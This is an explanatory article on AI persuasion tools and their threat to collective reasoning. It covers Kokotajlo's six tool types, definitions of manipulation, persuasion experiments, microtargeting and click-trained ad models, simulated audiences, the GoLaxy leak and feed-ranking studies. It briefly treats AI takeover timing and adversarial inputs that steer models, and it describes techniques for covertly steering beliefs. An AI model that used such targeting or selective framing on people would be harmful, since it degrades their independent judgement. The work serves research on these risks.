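# AI persuasion tools and their threat to how societies form beliefs

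## What a persuasion tool is, and what it could damage

A persuasion tool is a technique or system that makes it easier to move people towards a chosen belief, value or action. Advertisers, political campaigns and governments have long had such tools. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked what would happen if artificial intelligence (AI) made them much stronger before it transformed the world in other ways. His essay, hosted on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, is labelled "speculation".

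Kokotajlo mainly expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, with societies reasoning somewhat worse overall, which he described as "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". He thought even a small decline was worth knowing about, because a society that reasons worse is worse at noticing and solving all its problems, including AI safety and governance. He added that such a decline could make war, revolution, sectarian conflict and terrorism more likely. He gave a 5% chance that the problem matters more than AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

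Kokotajlo quoted a more extreme scenario from Wei Dai, a writer on the forum LessWrong, whose list of unusual AI disasters included "memetic warfare" (a contest between ideas that spread from mind to mind) so effective that it leaves everyone in effect mad. Kokotajlo thought this unlikely, though he had not ruled out extreme outcomes. Later in the essay, he wrote that the balance "may shift heavily" towards persuasion before other kinds of powerful AI arrive. This is hard to reconcile with the modest deterioration he described, unless that was his best guess and the heavy shift was a possibility he took seriously.

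He also quoted two LessWrong writers. Wei Dai imagined a system into which anyone could type a conclusion and an audience and get back the most convincing arguments for that audience. Anyone who joined a discussion would then risk having their values hijacked. Benquo asked whether most people already live in that world. If others exploit people who take arguments at face value, the sensible response is to ignore clever arguments and judge whether the speaker seems to be a friend. Benquo's remark is less dramatic but probably more important. People who ignore arguments to protect themselves will ignore good ones too, so the harm occurs even when persuasion fails.

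Kokotajlo listed six kinds of tool, most of which already existed in weak form when he wrote:

- An analyzer measures which messages work on which people, and guides what its owner writes and who sees it.
- A feed (Kokotajlo wrote "feeder") is a stream of posts, news, search results or summaries that an algorithm chooses.
- A chatbot talks to the target directly, nowadays by means of a language model, which is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write and converse.
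- A coach advises a human persuader, drawing on what it knows about the target, and never addresses the target itself.
- Drugs, in this context, are substances that would make a person more suggestible.
- An adversarial input is one that somebody finds by search and that makes a mind or a model respond as the searcher wants; Kokotajlo called it the "Imperius Curse" and presumed that it would work on AI systems and not on humans.

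### Persuasion and manipulation

A persuasion tool's message can be true and its sender well-meaning. An AI coach that helps a nurse persuade a frightened patient to have a necessary operation is a persuasion tool, and so is one that helps a fraudster. People usually distinguish such cases by how the influence works.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats persuasion as influence on a belief or action that the target could, at least in theory, resist. Coercion, by contrast, uses threats and other incentives too strong to refuse. The paper divides persuasion into two forms. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

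An older definition of manipulation, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote and *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) still uses, requires it to be intentional and covert. El-Sayed and colleagues' own definition omits both conditions. This is an advantage for AI, because people can judge what a chatbot's output does without first settling whether the chatbot intends anything.

Persuasion can cause harm through its process or through its outcome. For example, someone may use good reasons to persuade a parent to give a child a nutritious meal, and the child may turn out to be allergic to one of the ingredients. The outcome is bad even though the process was fine. Manipulation harms the process whatever the outcome, because it takes part of the decision away from the person making it.

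Suppose a campaigner who wants parents to refuse a vaccine accurately describes four real cases of children who fell seriously ill after receiving it. The campaigner doesn't mention that two million other children had the vaccine without trouble, or what the disease does. By one half of the definition this is rational persuasion, because the parents receive relevant facts. Yet El-Sayed and colleagues also list "cherry-picking" among their mechanisms of harmful persuasion, because it draws attention away from facts that may matter more. They concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", as this example shows.

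Their definition does suggest a rough test: would the message still persuade a reader who had also seen what the sender left out? The four cases would persuade few parents who knew about the two million, so the message counts as manipulation. The setting matters too. A barrister also selects true facts for a closing speech, but the jury knows this and hears the other side's selection next. A parent who sees the four cases in a feed may take them for a representative sample.

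Checking claims one at a time will not catch selective reporting. Kokotajlo was "pretty sure", though he offered no evidence, that it is a much bigger problem than fake news. Moldoveanu and Baum (2026), in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that public claims rest on chains of testimony, inference and trust, and that people with something to gain can omit or slant information anywhere along the chain. They argue that talk of echo chambers and spreading misinformation does not capture this. Even a single true fact can make a false conclusion believable. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, describes the rumours about the British lender Metro Bank that circulated on WhatsApp in 2019. The bank was solvent, but its share price really had fallen, and customers withdrew their money.

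### What collective epistemology means

Kokotajlo used "collective epistemology" to mean how well a whole society forms true beliefs, corrects its errors and notices problems. This can improve even as the average accuracy of individual people's beliefs falls, or the reverse.

Suppose 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question on their own, and each is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, because the errors mostly cancel. Now suppose all 101 ask the same adviser, who is right 80% of the time, and repeat the answer. Each person is now more accurate, but the majority's accuracy has fallen from 98% to 80%. When the adviser is wrong, all 101 are wrong, and nobody holds a different answer that might prompt the others to check. When people answered on their own, about forty would have disagreed with the majority on a typical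 question.

Real people read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so their errors are never quite independent. The 98% is therefore an ideal, and the direction of the effect matters more than the figure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, describes how language models could make people's errors less independent. If many people consult the same three to five models before making up their minds, the crowd holds only about as many separate opinions as there are models. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) adds that too much communication can bring a group to agreement too early. For the same reason, *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), which simulates researchers who adopt an AI system's recommendations, scores the average quality of their methods separately from how long they keep trying different ones.

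A persuasion tool used by one sender resembles the shared adviser because it pushes many people the same way at once. It would do so even if the sender were usually right.

The nearest thing to a framework for judging whether a society's collective epistemology has got worse comes from work on "epistemic security". *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) calls a society epistemically secure if it reliably wards off threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes, acquires and assesses reliable information. The paper names four sources of trouble, of which only the first has much to do with falsehood as such: hostile actors and people making honest mistakes can interfere with these processes more easily than before, abundant information spreads attention thin, closed communities reject whatever challenges them, and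 new technology makes it harder to judge a source.

Their definition does not come with a score, but it points to four things one could measure.

| Measure | What to look for | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How many people hold correct beliefs on questions with known answers | A false rumour becomes common belief |
| Error correction | How long a widespread mistake survives once good evidence against it is public | The correction exists and nobody takes it up |
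| Trust in reliable sources | Whether people believe good sources more than bad ones | People believe everyone, or no one |
| Agreement on action | Whether people can settle on a response while it would still help | Each group acts on its own version of events |

Trust is the easiest of these to misread. Seger reports that only 43% of Britons think their government is trustworthy, but a low figure is bad only to the extent that the government deserves more trust. Trust should follow reliability. In *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger describes a case where it doesn't: someone receives a text message warning of a high risk of a nuclear strike on the nearest city, and their first thought is that it is probably fake. Nobody has persuaded this person of anything untrue, but they would disregard a real warning.

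### Why the order of events matters

Kokotajlo was concerned with the years before transformative AI, by which he meant roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. AI persuasion might improve early because it does not require matching people at everything. A chatbot that could not run a company or design an experiment might still learn from millions of conversations which arguments work on which people. He also thought in 2020 that language models were advancing faster than the rest of AI, and several of the six tools depend on them.

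If persuasion does improve first, voters and officials would have to decide what to do about advanced AI, weighing warnings from researchers against assurances from companies, with their judgement already impaired. Kokotajlo thought the date that matters for an AI takeover is when it becomes too late to reduce the risk, which may be well before any AI takes control. Worse collective reasoning brings that date closer even if AI itself advances no faster. He also thought that a decline in reasoning only among the people who work on AI risk, or among those they hope to influence, would be almost as bad as a general one.

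Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), raises a similar worry without forecasting any decline in how well societies reason. She argues that societies need more and more epistemic security because the crises they must prepare for are becoming more demanding. A society could then fall short even if it reasons as well as before. Kokotajlo's argument depends on persuasion improving faster than the defences against it. Seger's would hold even if defences kept pace, but it requires future crises to be harder than past ones.

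### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of the evidence on whether AI persuades people comes from one type of experiment. A participant reads a statement, such as a proposed government policy, and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to a conversation with a persuader or a control conversation about something unrelated. Afterwards they rate the statement again.

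Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so that a difference between them at the end comes from the conversation or from chance. The control conversation deals with a subtler problem. People's answers drift when someone asks them the same question twice, and a pleasant chat may make them more agreeable about everything. The control group drifts too, and the researchers subtract its result. With invented numbers:

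- Persuasion group: average agreement 50 before, 61 after.
- Control group: average agreement 50 before, 52 after.
- Difference between the groups afterwards: 61 − 52 = 9.
- Persuasive effect: 9 percentage points.

The persuasive effect is therefore the average shift in agreement compared with the control group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used essentially this measure with 76,977 British adults. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), ordinary people recruited online shifted agreement by 4.7 points more than a control chat on a non-political topic did, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions shifted it by 8.3 points more. The invented nine points would be an excellent result for a human.

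An average shift of nine points could mean that everyone moved by nine points or that one person in ten moved by ninety, so it does not show that 9% of people changed sides. Some researchers therefore also record what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) counted signatures on real petitions and used conversations about neutral subjects, such as recycling, as controls. The average also does not show whether participants ended up closer to the truth, or whether they would notice if they had not, which are the things that matter for collective epistemology.

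The design also guarantees that the conversation takes place, which may not happen outside the laboratory. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes about ten times as far as eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly inserted arguments during everyday use.

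## Analyzers: tools that test and target messages

Focus groups and A/B tests are simple analyzers. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of an ad to randomly chosen groups and compares the responses. AI makes some of this work much cheaper. How much that helps persuaders depends on whether those parts of the work were what limited them.

### The loop

Suppose a campaign wants people to support a new railway line. It would go through six steps:

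1. Collect data. The campaign obtains voter records, survey answers and whatever people have revealed online.
2. Infer traits. It guesses who commutes, who worries about taxes and who distrusts the government. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* discusses software that infers personality from the text a person reads.
3. Generate variants. A language model writes fifty versions of the case, about journey times, jobs, clean air and so on.
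4. Test them. The campaign shows each version to a random sample and asks how far people now support the line.
5. Send the winner to the right audience. This may mean one version for everybody or a different one for each group.
6. Repeat, using the new responses to choose the next variants.

The campaign could gain from this in three ways. Its messages might become more persuasive on average, it might match them to people better, or it might learn sooner which ones work, while there is still time to use them.

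People often confuse the first two. For example, a campaign might have two messages and two equally large groups to reach. The message about journey times moves commuters by 4 points and pensioners by 2, and the message about jobs moves commuters by 1 and pensioners by 3. Picking messages at random gains 2.5 points on average. Sending everyone the journey-time message gains 3, and sending each group its better message gains 3.5. Half of the one-point improvement over random comes from choosing the better message overall, but anyone who compared targeted messages only with random ones would attribute all of it to targeting. *Does Microtargeting Work?*, a set of slides on an experiment with ads about Joe Biden, makes the same distinction between "better ads" and "better allocations".

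### What testing can gain

The best evidence on how much messages differ comes from campaigns' own tests. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through the testing company Swayable. The experiments covered 617 video ads and more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had Swayable's complete archive, so campaigns could not hide their failures. Some of the researchers have a financial interest in the company.

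In the 2020 races below the presidential level, the average ad shifted stated vote choice by 1.2 points immediately afterwards. The ads' true effects had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 0.5 points, although the data were also compatible with almost no spread. Hewitt and colleagues checked common beliefs about good ads, such as that they should be angry, be full of facts or feature ordinary people. Hardly any of these features predicted success consistently from one set of races to the next, so a campaign that wants the better ad has to test. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suggests that young, highly political campaign staff mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters.

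To see how much testing gains, take the spread of 0.5 points and assume that measured effects correlate 0.6 with true ones, because any test on a limited sample is partly luck. If true effects follow a bell curve, the campaign can expect the message that tests best to beat an average message by

0.6 × 0.5 × the expected maximum,

where the expected maximum is how many standard deviations the best of that many random draws lies above the average. The table also gives a rough cost. If answers vary by about 20 points from person to person, even after allowing for what each person thought beforehand, a test needs about 900 respondents per message to reach a correlation of 0.6. Hewitt and colleagues put the price of a respondent at $2.50.

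| Messages tested | Expected maximum | Gain over an average message | Respondents | Cost of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 points | 9,000 | $22,500 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 points | 90,000 | $225,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 points | 900,000 | $2,250,000 |

Testing the first ten messages gains 0.46 points for $22,500, and testing the other 990 adds 0.51 points for another $2.2 million. Returns diminish because exceptional messages are rare and the best one so far gets harder to beat. Testing more messages without recruiting more people can reduce the gain. If the campaign spread its 9,000 respondents over 100 messages, the correlation would fall to about 0.23 and the gain to 0.29 points, because the top-scoring message would owe most of its lead to chance.

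A language model makes messages almost free to write, but testing them on real respondents costs as much as before. The model would help more if it improved the average message, wrote messages that differed more from one another (doubling the spread would at least double the gain), or made measurement cheaper.

Testing also favours better-funded campaigns. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, testing gained 1,581 extra votes for a campaign with $1 million to spend and 15,197 for one with $5 million, nearly ten times as many votes for five times the money. The researchers assumed that differences between ads' effects shrink in proportion when the ads move from a survey to real voters, which, as far as they knew, nobody had tested.

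### Whether matching adds more

Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) ran one of the most thorough tests of targeting. They first showed more than 23,000 people video ads about a citizenship bill and a universal basic income. They then used a machine-learning model to estimate from the results which ad would work best on which kind of person. Finally, they showed each of more than 5,000 new participants either the ad chosen for their type, the best ad overall, a random ad, or only basic information about the policy.

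MIT News reports in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* that targeting by one characteristic, such as party, could move support 70% more than the single best ad did. Adding more characteristics did not increase the effect. According to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the advantage depended on the setting. On immigration, targeting was more than twice as persuasive as the single best message. In a second experiment, where the campaign could choose a different issue for each person, targeting did no better than showing everyone one good ad.

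Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to write the messages as well as match them to readers. The 8,587 American participants each gave ten facts about themselves, such as age, religion and party, and most then read a 200-word message that GPT-4 had just written. GPT-4's prompt included one to nine of the reader's real attributes, or false attributes, or none.

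Untailored messages moved agreement by 6.20 points, correctly tailored ones by 4.83 and wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The difference between untailored and correctly tailored messages could easily be chance, though on sanctions against China the tailored messages did clearly worse (7.29 points against 11.94). Giving GPT-4 more attributes to tailor to made no clear difference.

These results may differ because Tappin's model had learned from thousands of real reactions which ad suited which group, while GPT-4 had only a description of the reader and what it had learned about such people in training. Hackenburg and Margetts think GPT-4 may have used off-putting stereotypes. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) fits this explanation. In one of its two studies, people wrote donation appeals for their own demographic group, and personalised appeals raised more than generic ones. In the other,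 people wrote for several groups, and personalised appeals no longer had an advantage.

Some null results may also have missed a small benefit. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 shifted opinions on immigration and schools by about 2.5 to 4 points and that tailoring made no clear difference. Each of its two experiments had about 1,800 participants, a sample suited to detecting differences of 2 points or more. In the testing example above, even the best of 1,000 messages gained less than 2 points, so tailoring could have helped as much and gone undetected.

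Studies that favour personalised messages often measure something easier to change than opinion. Matz and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 participants, in which ChatGPT's personalised messages had significantly more influence than its generic ones, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* describes the finding more narrowly, as one about which messages people perceive as persuasive, and a reader can rate an argument highly but still disagree with its conclusion.

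*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* estimates that matching ads to personality would lead 2,490 more people in every 100,000 to rate an ad's persuasiveness above the midpoint of a five-point scale. The same caution applies to this figure, because it doesn't count people whose minds the ad changed.

Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) lists this as evidence for tailoring, but because the comparison is with people, the figure also includes any advantage GPT-4 had without the details.

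Newer studies don't support the stronger claims for personalisation either. Very finely targeted climate messages were not "a uniquely powerful persuasion weapon" (LSE Impact Blog, 2025), and the large British experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also found little benefit. Matching probably helps when a campaign has learned from real reactions which groups respond differently, and matching on one characteristic may be enough. There is much less evidence that a campaign can use a detailed personal profile to find the one argument somebody can't resist.

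Most of these experiments test whether a message moves people towards a policy, but targeting has other uses, such as discouraging people from voting. Young Mie Kim's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison recorded the ads that more than 10,000 Americans saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. On Wisconsin, the university's alumni magazine, reports that people who saw vote-suppressing messages on Facebook were 1.9% less likely to vote. Advertisers had chosen who saw those messages, so the people who saw them may already have differed from those who didn't. Even if targeting makes such messages no more persuasive, it is still useful to advertisers because it keeps the messages away from people who would denounce them.

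### Learning from clicks

An advertising platform can test messages on its users, who constantly respond to ads, instead of paying survey respondents. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used such responses to improve a language model that Meta offers to advertisers for rewriting their ads.

They collected past cases in which an advertiser had run different texts with the same image and audience, and labelled the text with more clicks per view as the better one. They trained a second model on these pairs to score any ad text. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it produces high-scoring output more often, with penalties for writing too much or differing too much from the original model.

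In a ten-week trial in 2024, 34,849 US advertisers were randomly given either a click-trained model or one that had only learned to imitate good ads. Advertisers with the click-trained model got 6.7% more clicks per view, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

These advertisers also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, and Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best. Some of the gain may come from having more candidates to choose from, as in the table above, and the study doesn't separate this from better writing. The model also learned only once, from old data, rather than in a continuous loop. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a system closer to a continuous loop, which judges generated ads by the clicks they get in online tests against human-written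 ones.

Jiang and colleagues use clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to make a reliable training signal. Clicks are a weaker stand-in for changes in political belief. People click on things that puzzle or infuriate them, and many who click on a party's ad already support the party, so a campaign that maximised clicks might end up appealing mainly to people who already support it. An ad can also change the mind of someone who never clicks on it.

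David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that Facebook can learn whether somebody bought a product, but reliable information about votes and attitudes is much harder to get. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo expected AI to narrow this gap by estimating people's ideology with little effort, which would let developers train systems to change it. He thought this feedback would be much faster than the delayed, noisy signals earlier propagandists relied on. That is plausible for people who write about politics online, but less so for the many who don't.

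### Simulated audiences

A campaign can also use a language model to simulate respondents' reactions instead of paying real people. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, call these simulated groups "digital focus-groups". Some evidence suggests they work. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes AI-generated personas that reproduced most of the main findings of a set of media experiments.

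Predicting which of several similar messages will work best is harder. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) reports that the best current models score only 40.8 out of 100 on a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human responses. It also cites a study in which simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy. This bias is a problem for persuaders because those are the people their messages are meant for.

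Having a model role-play elaborate personas may not help either. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) compared a panel of ten invented readers with a single generic reader on headline tests from the website Upworthy, and the panel ranked the headlines less accurately. Adding more simulated readers would not remove the mistakes they share because they all come from the same model.

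A poor simulator could still be useful for choosing which messages to test on real people. This is one way cheap text could become valuable even though real respondents remain expensive. Suppose the simulator's predictions correlate 0.2 with messages' true effects. Choosing the best of 1,000 messages by simulation alone would gain about 0.32 points, less than testing ten messages on real people. But the campaign could use the simulator to cut the 1,000 messages to ten and test those on 9,000 people. By the same arithmetic as before, this would gain about 0.7 points, nearly as much as testing 100 messages on 90,000 people. The 0.2 is invented, and a simulator that systematically ranked bad messages above good ones would leave the campaign worse off than picking the ten at random.

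### GoLaxy

In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. According to the researchers and the *New York Times*, the documents describe a system that gathers social-media data, builds psychological profiles and writes tailored propaganda. The documents also indicate that the company held profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. The reports link GoLaxy to influence work in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied building such profiling tools or doing such work.

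If the documents are genuine, they show that GoLaxy planned to connect most of the loop and had collected data for it. They don't show how well the system worked, and companies that sell to governments have reason to exaggerate. The reports did not show that GoLaxy had run a campaign against American voters, or measure whether its messages changed anyone's beliefs. Given the results of experiments on targeting, the psychological profiles may add less persuasive power than the reports' emphasis on them suggests.

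### True messages about public health

A health service could use the same tools to explain a vaccine. Jiang and colleagues suggest vaccination campaigns as one use of their method. Hewitt and colleagues cite a study of 22 messages encouraging flu vaccination, all of which increased vaccination, by 1 to 3 percentage points. Some of that variation is probably due to chance. But if it were all real, a service writing to a million people would get 20,000 more vaccinations from the best message than from the worst. It would be hard to justify giving up that gain on the grounds that testing is manipulative.

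Whether the service misleads people can depend on how it measures success. If it picks the message that produces the most vaccinations, it may pick one that leaves out the side effects, which would mislead by selection, as the anti-vaccine campaigner's four true cases did. It could instead pick the message that leaves the most people able to say correctly what the vaccine does, how often it causes harm and who should avoid it. The analyzer would then be a tool for explaining, but fewer people would get vaccinated whenever the clearest message isn't the most persuasive.

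In a deadly outbreak, that loss might be too great. A reasonable compromise would be to require the important facts in every version and then choose the most effective one. Targeting needs a further safeguard. Pregnant women and 80-year-olds need different information, but if each group sees only the facts most likely to persuade it, outsiders can't tell what the service has left out. Publishing every version and who received it would let doctors and journalists check for omissions.

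## Feeds: algorithms that choose what people see

Unlike an analyzer, which helps one sender choose a message, a feed selects from everyone's messages, and its users rarely learn what it left out. The companies that run feeds want people to keep using the app, so they show each person the posts that person is most likely to react to. This can change what people believe even though most feeds aren't designed to promote a particular belief.

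### How a ranking system works

X (2026), the social network formerly called Twitter, has published documentation of the system behind its main feed. When somebody opens the feed, the system goes through four steps:

1. Gather candidates. It collects recent posts from accounts the person follows, and uses their past behaviour to find posts by strangers. It discards duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts.
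2. Predict reactions. A model estimates the probability that this person will like each post, reply to it, click on it, report it and so on.
3. Add up the predictions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. Reactions that X wants have positive weights, and reactions such as blocking the author have negative ones.
4. Sort. The posts with the highest scores go to the top, after some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of an author who would otherwise fill the feed.

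The formula for the third step is

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability) over all reactions.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a later version of the code, from August 2026. The system starts with a few thousand candidate posts, predicts about sixty things about each and shows 35. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. The system multiplies each weight by the probability that this viewer will react that way. Past reactions don't enter the formula, so some people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. A one-in-10,000 chance of a report lowers a post's score by 0.023 points, slightly less than a 5% chance of a like adds.

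The choice of weights can matter more than anything in the posts. Suppose a model predicts how one person would react to three posts about the planned railway line. One set of weights assigns 5 to replies and 0.5 each to likes and clicks, while the other assigns 5 to clicks and 0.5 each to likes and replies.

| Post | Like | Reply | Click | Score when replies count most | Score when clicks count most |
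|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry post calling the line's supporters corrupt | 4% | 6% | 1% | 0.325 | 0.100 |
| Joke about late trains | 20% | 2% | 2% | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Link to an explanation of the costs | 6% | 1% | 12% | 0.140 | 0.635 |

The order of the posts reverses. A company might choose the first set to encourage conversation and the second to send readers to news sites. Even if nobody at the company has an opinion about the railway, the choice determines whether a user who reads only the top post learns what the line costs or reads a claim that its supporters are crooks.

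Publishing the weights doesn't reveal which posts a feed promotes, because the ranking also depends on the probabilities. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that these probabilities come from models trained on users' behaviour, which Twitter could not release without violating users' privacy. Researchers therefore have to collect real feeds to find out what they promote.

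### Three ways a feed can mislead

Engagement optimisation, which means adjusting a system to increase how much or how long people use it, can make a feed favour inflammatory or misleading posts as a side effect. The feed's owner can also deliberately make it favour a person or a cause. Even when every post shown is true, the selection can leave people with a false picture. The same feed can do all of these at once.

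In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's choices.

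The users rated the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected slightly higher overall than those in the chronological list, but they valued its political tweets less. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm on. A more recent study of 715 American users also found that X's algorithm promotes posts that make people angry and that replies make such posts more visible, according to 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026).

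One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want to see. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets this way, anger and hostility fell, mainly because there were fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before. The remedy could therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from. A platform has far more, including some civil posts by opponents, so it might do better.

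An owner can tilt a feed by multiplying some of the scores. In the railway example, when replies count most, multiplying the explanation's score by 2.5 would move it from the bottom to the top, and the user would see nothing unusual. Twitter openly did something similar in 2023, multiplying the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four, according to Narayanan. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann says that earlier versions of the code also gave preference to posts by Elon Musk, X's owner.

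A lopsided feed does not prove that its owner tilted it deliberately. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes an experiment in which Twitter kept nearly two million randomly chosen accounts on a chronological feed. According to the summary in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones. This was before Musk bought the company, and right-leaning posts may simply have attracted more reactions. Proving intent would require evidence of the owner's choices, such as internal messages or a line of code. Such evidence is harder to find now that a trained model does most of the ranking, although the EU's auditing rules may help.

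### Whether feeds change minds

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta ran three experiments on consenting users. The best known, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw 43% less uncivil content but 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Facebook's algorithm had apparently been promoting uncivil content while holding back untrustworthy sources, so turning it off was not a clear improvement.

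The users' political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party did not detectably change. The other two experiments removed reshared posts and reduced posts from like-minded sources, and neither had a significant effect on political attitudes. According to Reason (2023), Guess and colleagues concluded that their findings "rule out even modest effects".

That conclusion holds only for taking the algorithm away from people who already had it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both removing the algorithm and introducing it. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter of them had used the chronological feed before. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each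 switch changed people's answers and behaviour compared with those who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans, such as immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
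| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes from switching the algorithm off could easily be due to chance. Switching it on may have had more effect because it showed people posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists (last row). People still see posts from the accounts they follow when they return to a chronological feed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who were switched to the algorithmic one for the experiment ended up with 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who weren't switched. Turning an algorithm off therefore doesn't restore the feed that a person would have had without it. This could also explain the results at Meta, where most people had used the algorithm for a long time.

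Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed differ from other users, for example by being more easily swayed by unfamiliar posts. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, but could not rule out differences in personality. The comparison also rests on only about 1,200 people. Opinions shifted mostly among Republicans and independents, so the feed probably pushed people further the way they already leaned and converted few opponents.

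Neither switch changed which party people supported or increased affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the other party). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, did change affective polarisation, using a browser extension that rearranged people's X feeds. A language model identified political posts that combined several undesirable features, such as contempt for the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation. For a week, the extension pushed these posts far down some people's feeds and inserted extra ones into others'. The experiment ran during the 2024 election campaign, and 1,256 people completed it.

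People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, but both changes are small on this scale, and either effect could plausibly be close to zero. The final survey came only a day after the experiment ended, and by then the differences in anger that people had reported while scrolling had disappeared.

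Several things could explain why the three projects found different effects:

- Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts, and cut exposure to them by 91%. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of them may cancel out.
- X users saw much more politics. About half the posts in Gauthier and colleagues' sample were political, compared with 13.5% of what participants saw on Facebook.
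- Opinions on current issues may change faster than party loyalty, as the University of St.Gallen suggests in its account of the X experiment.

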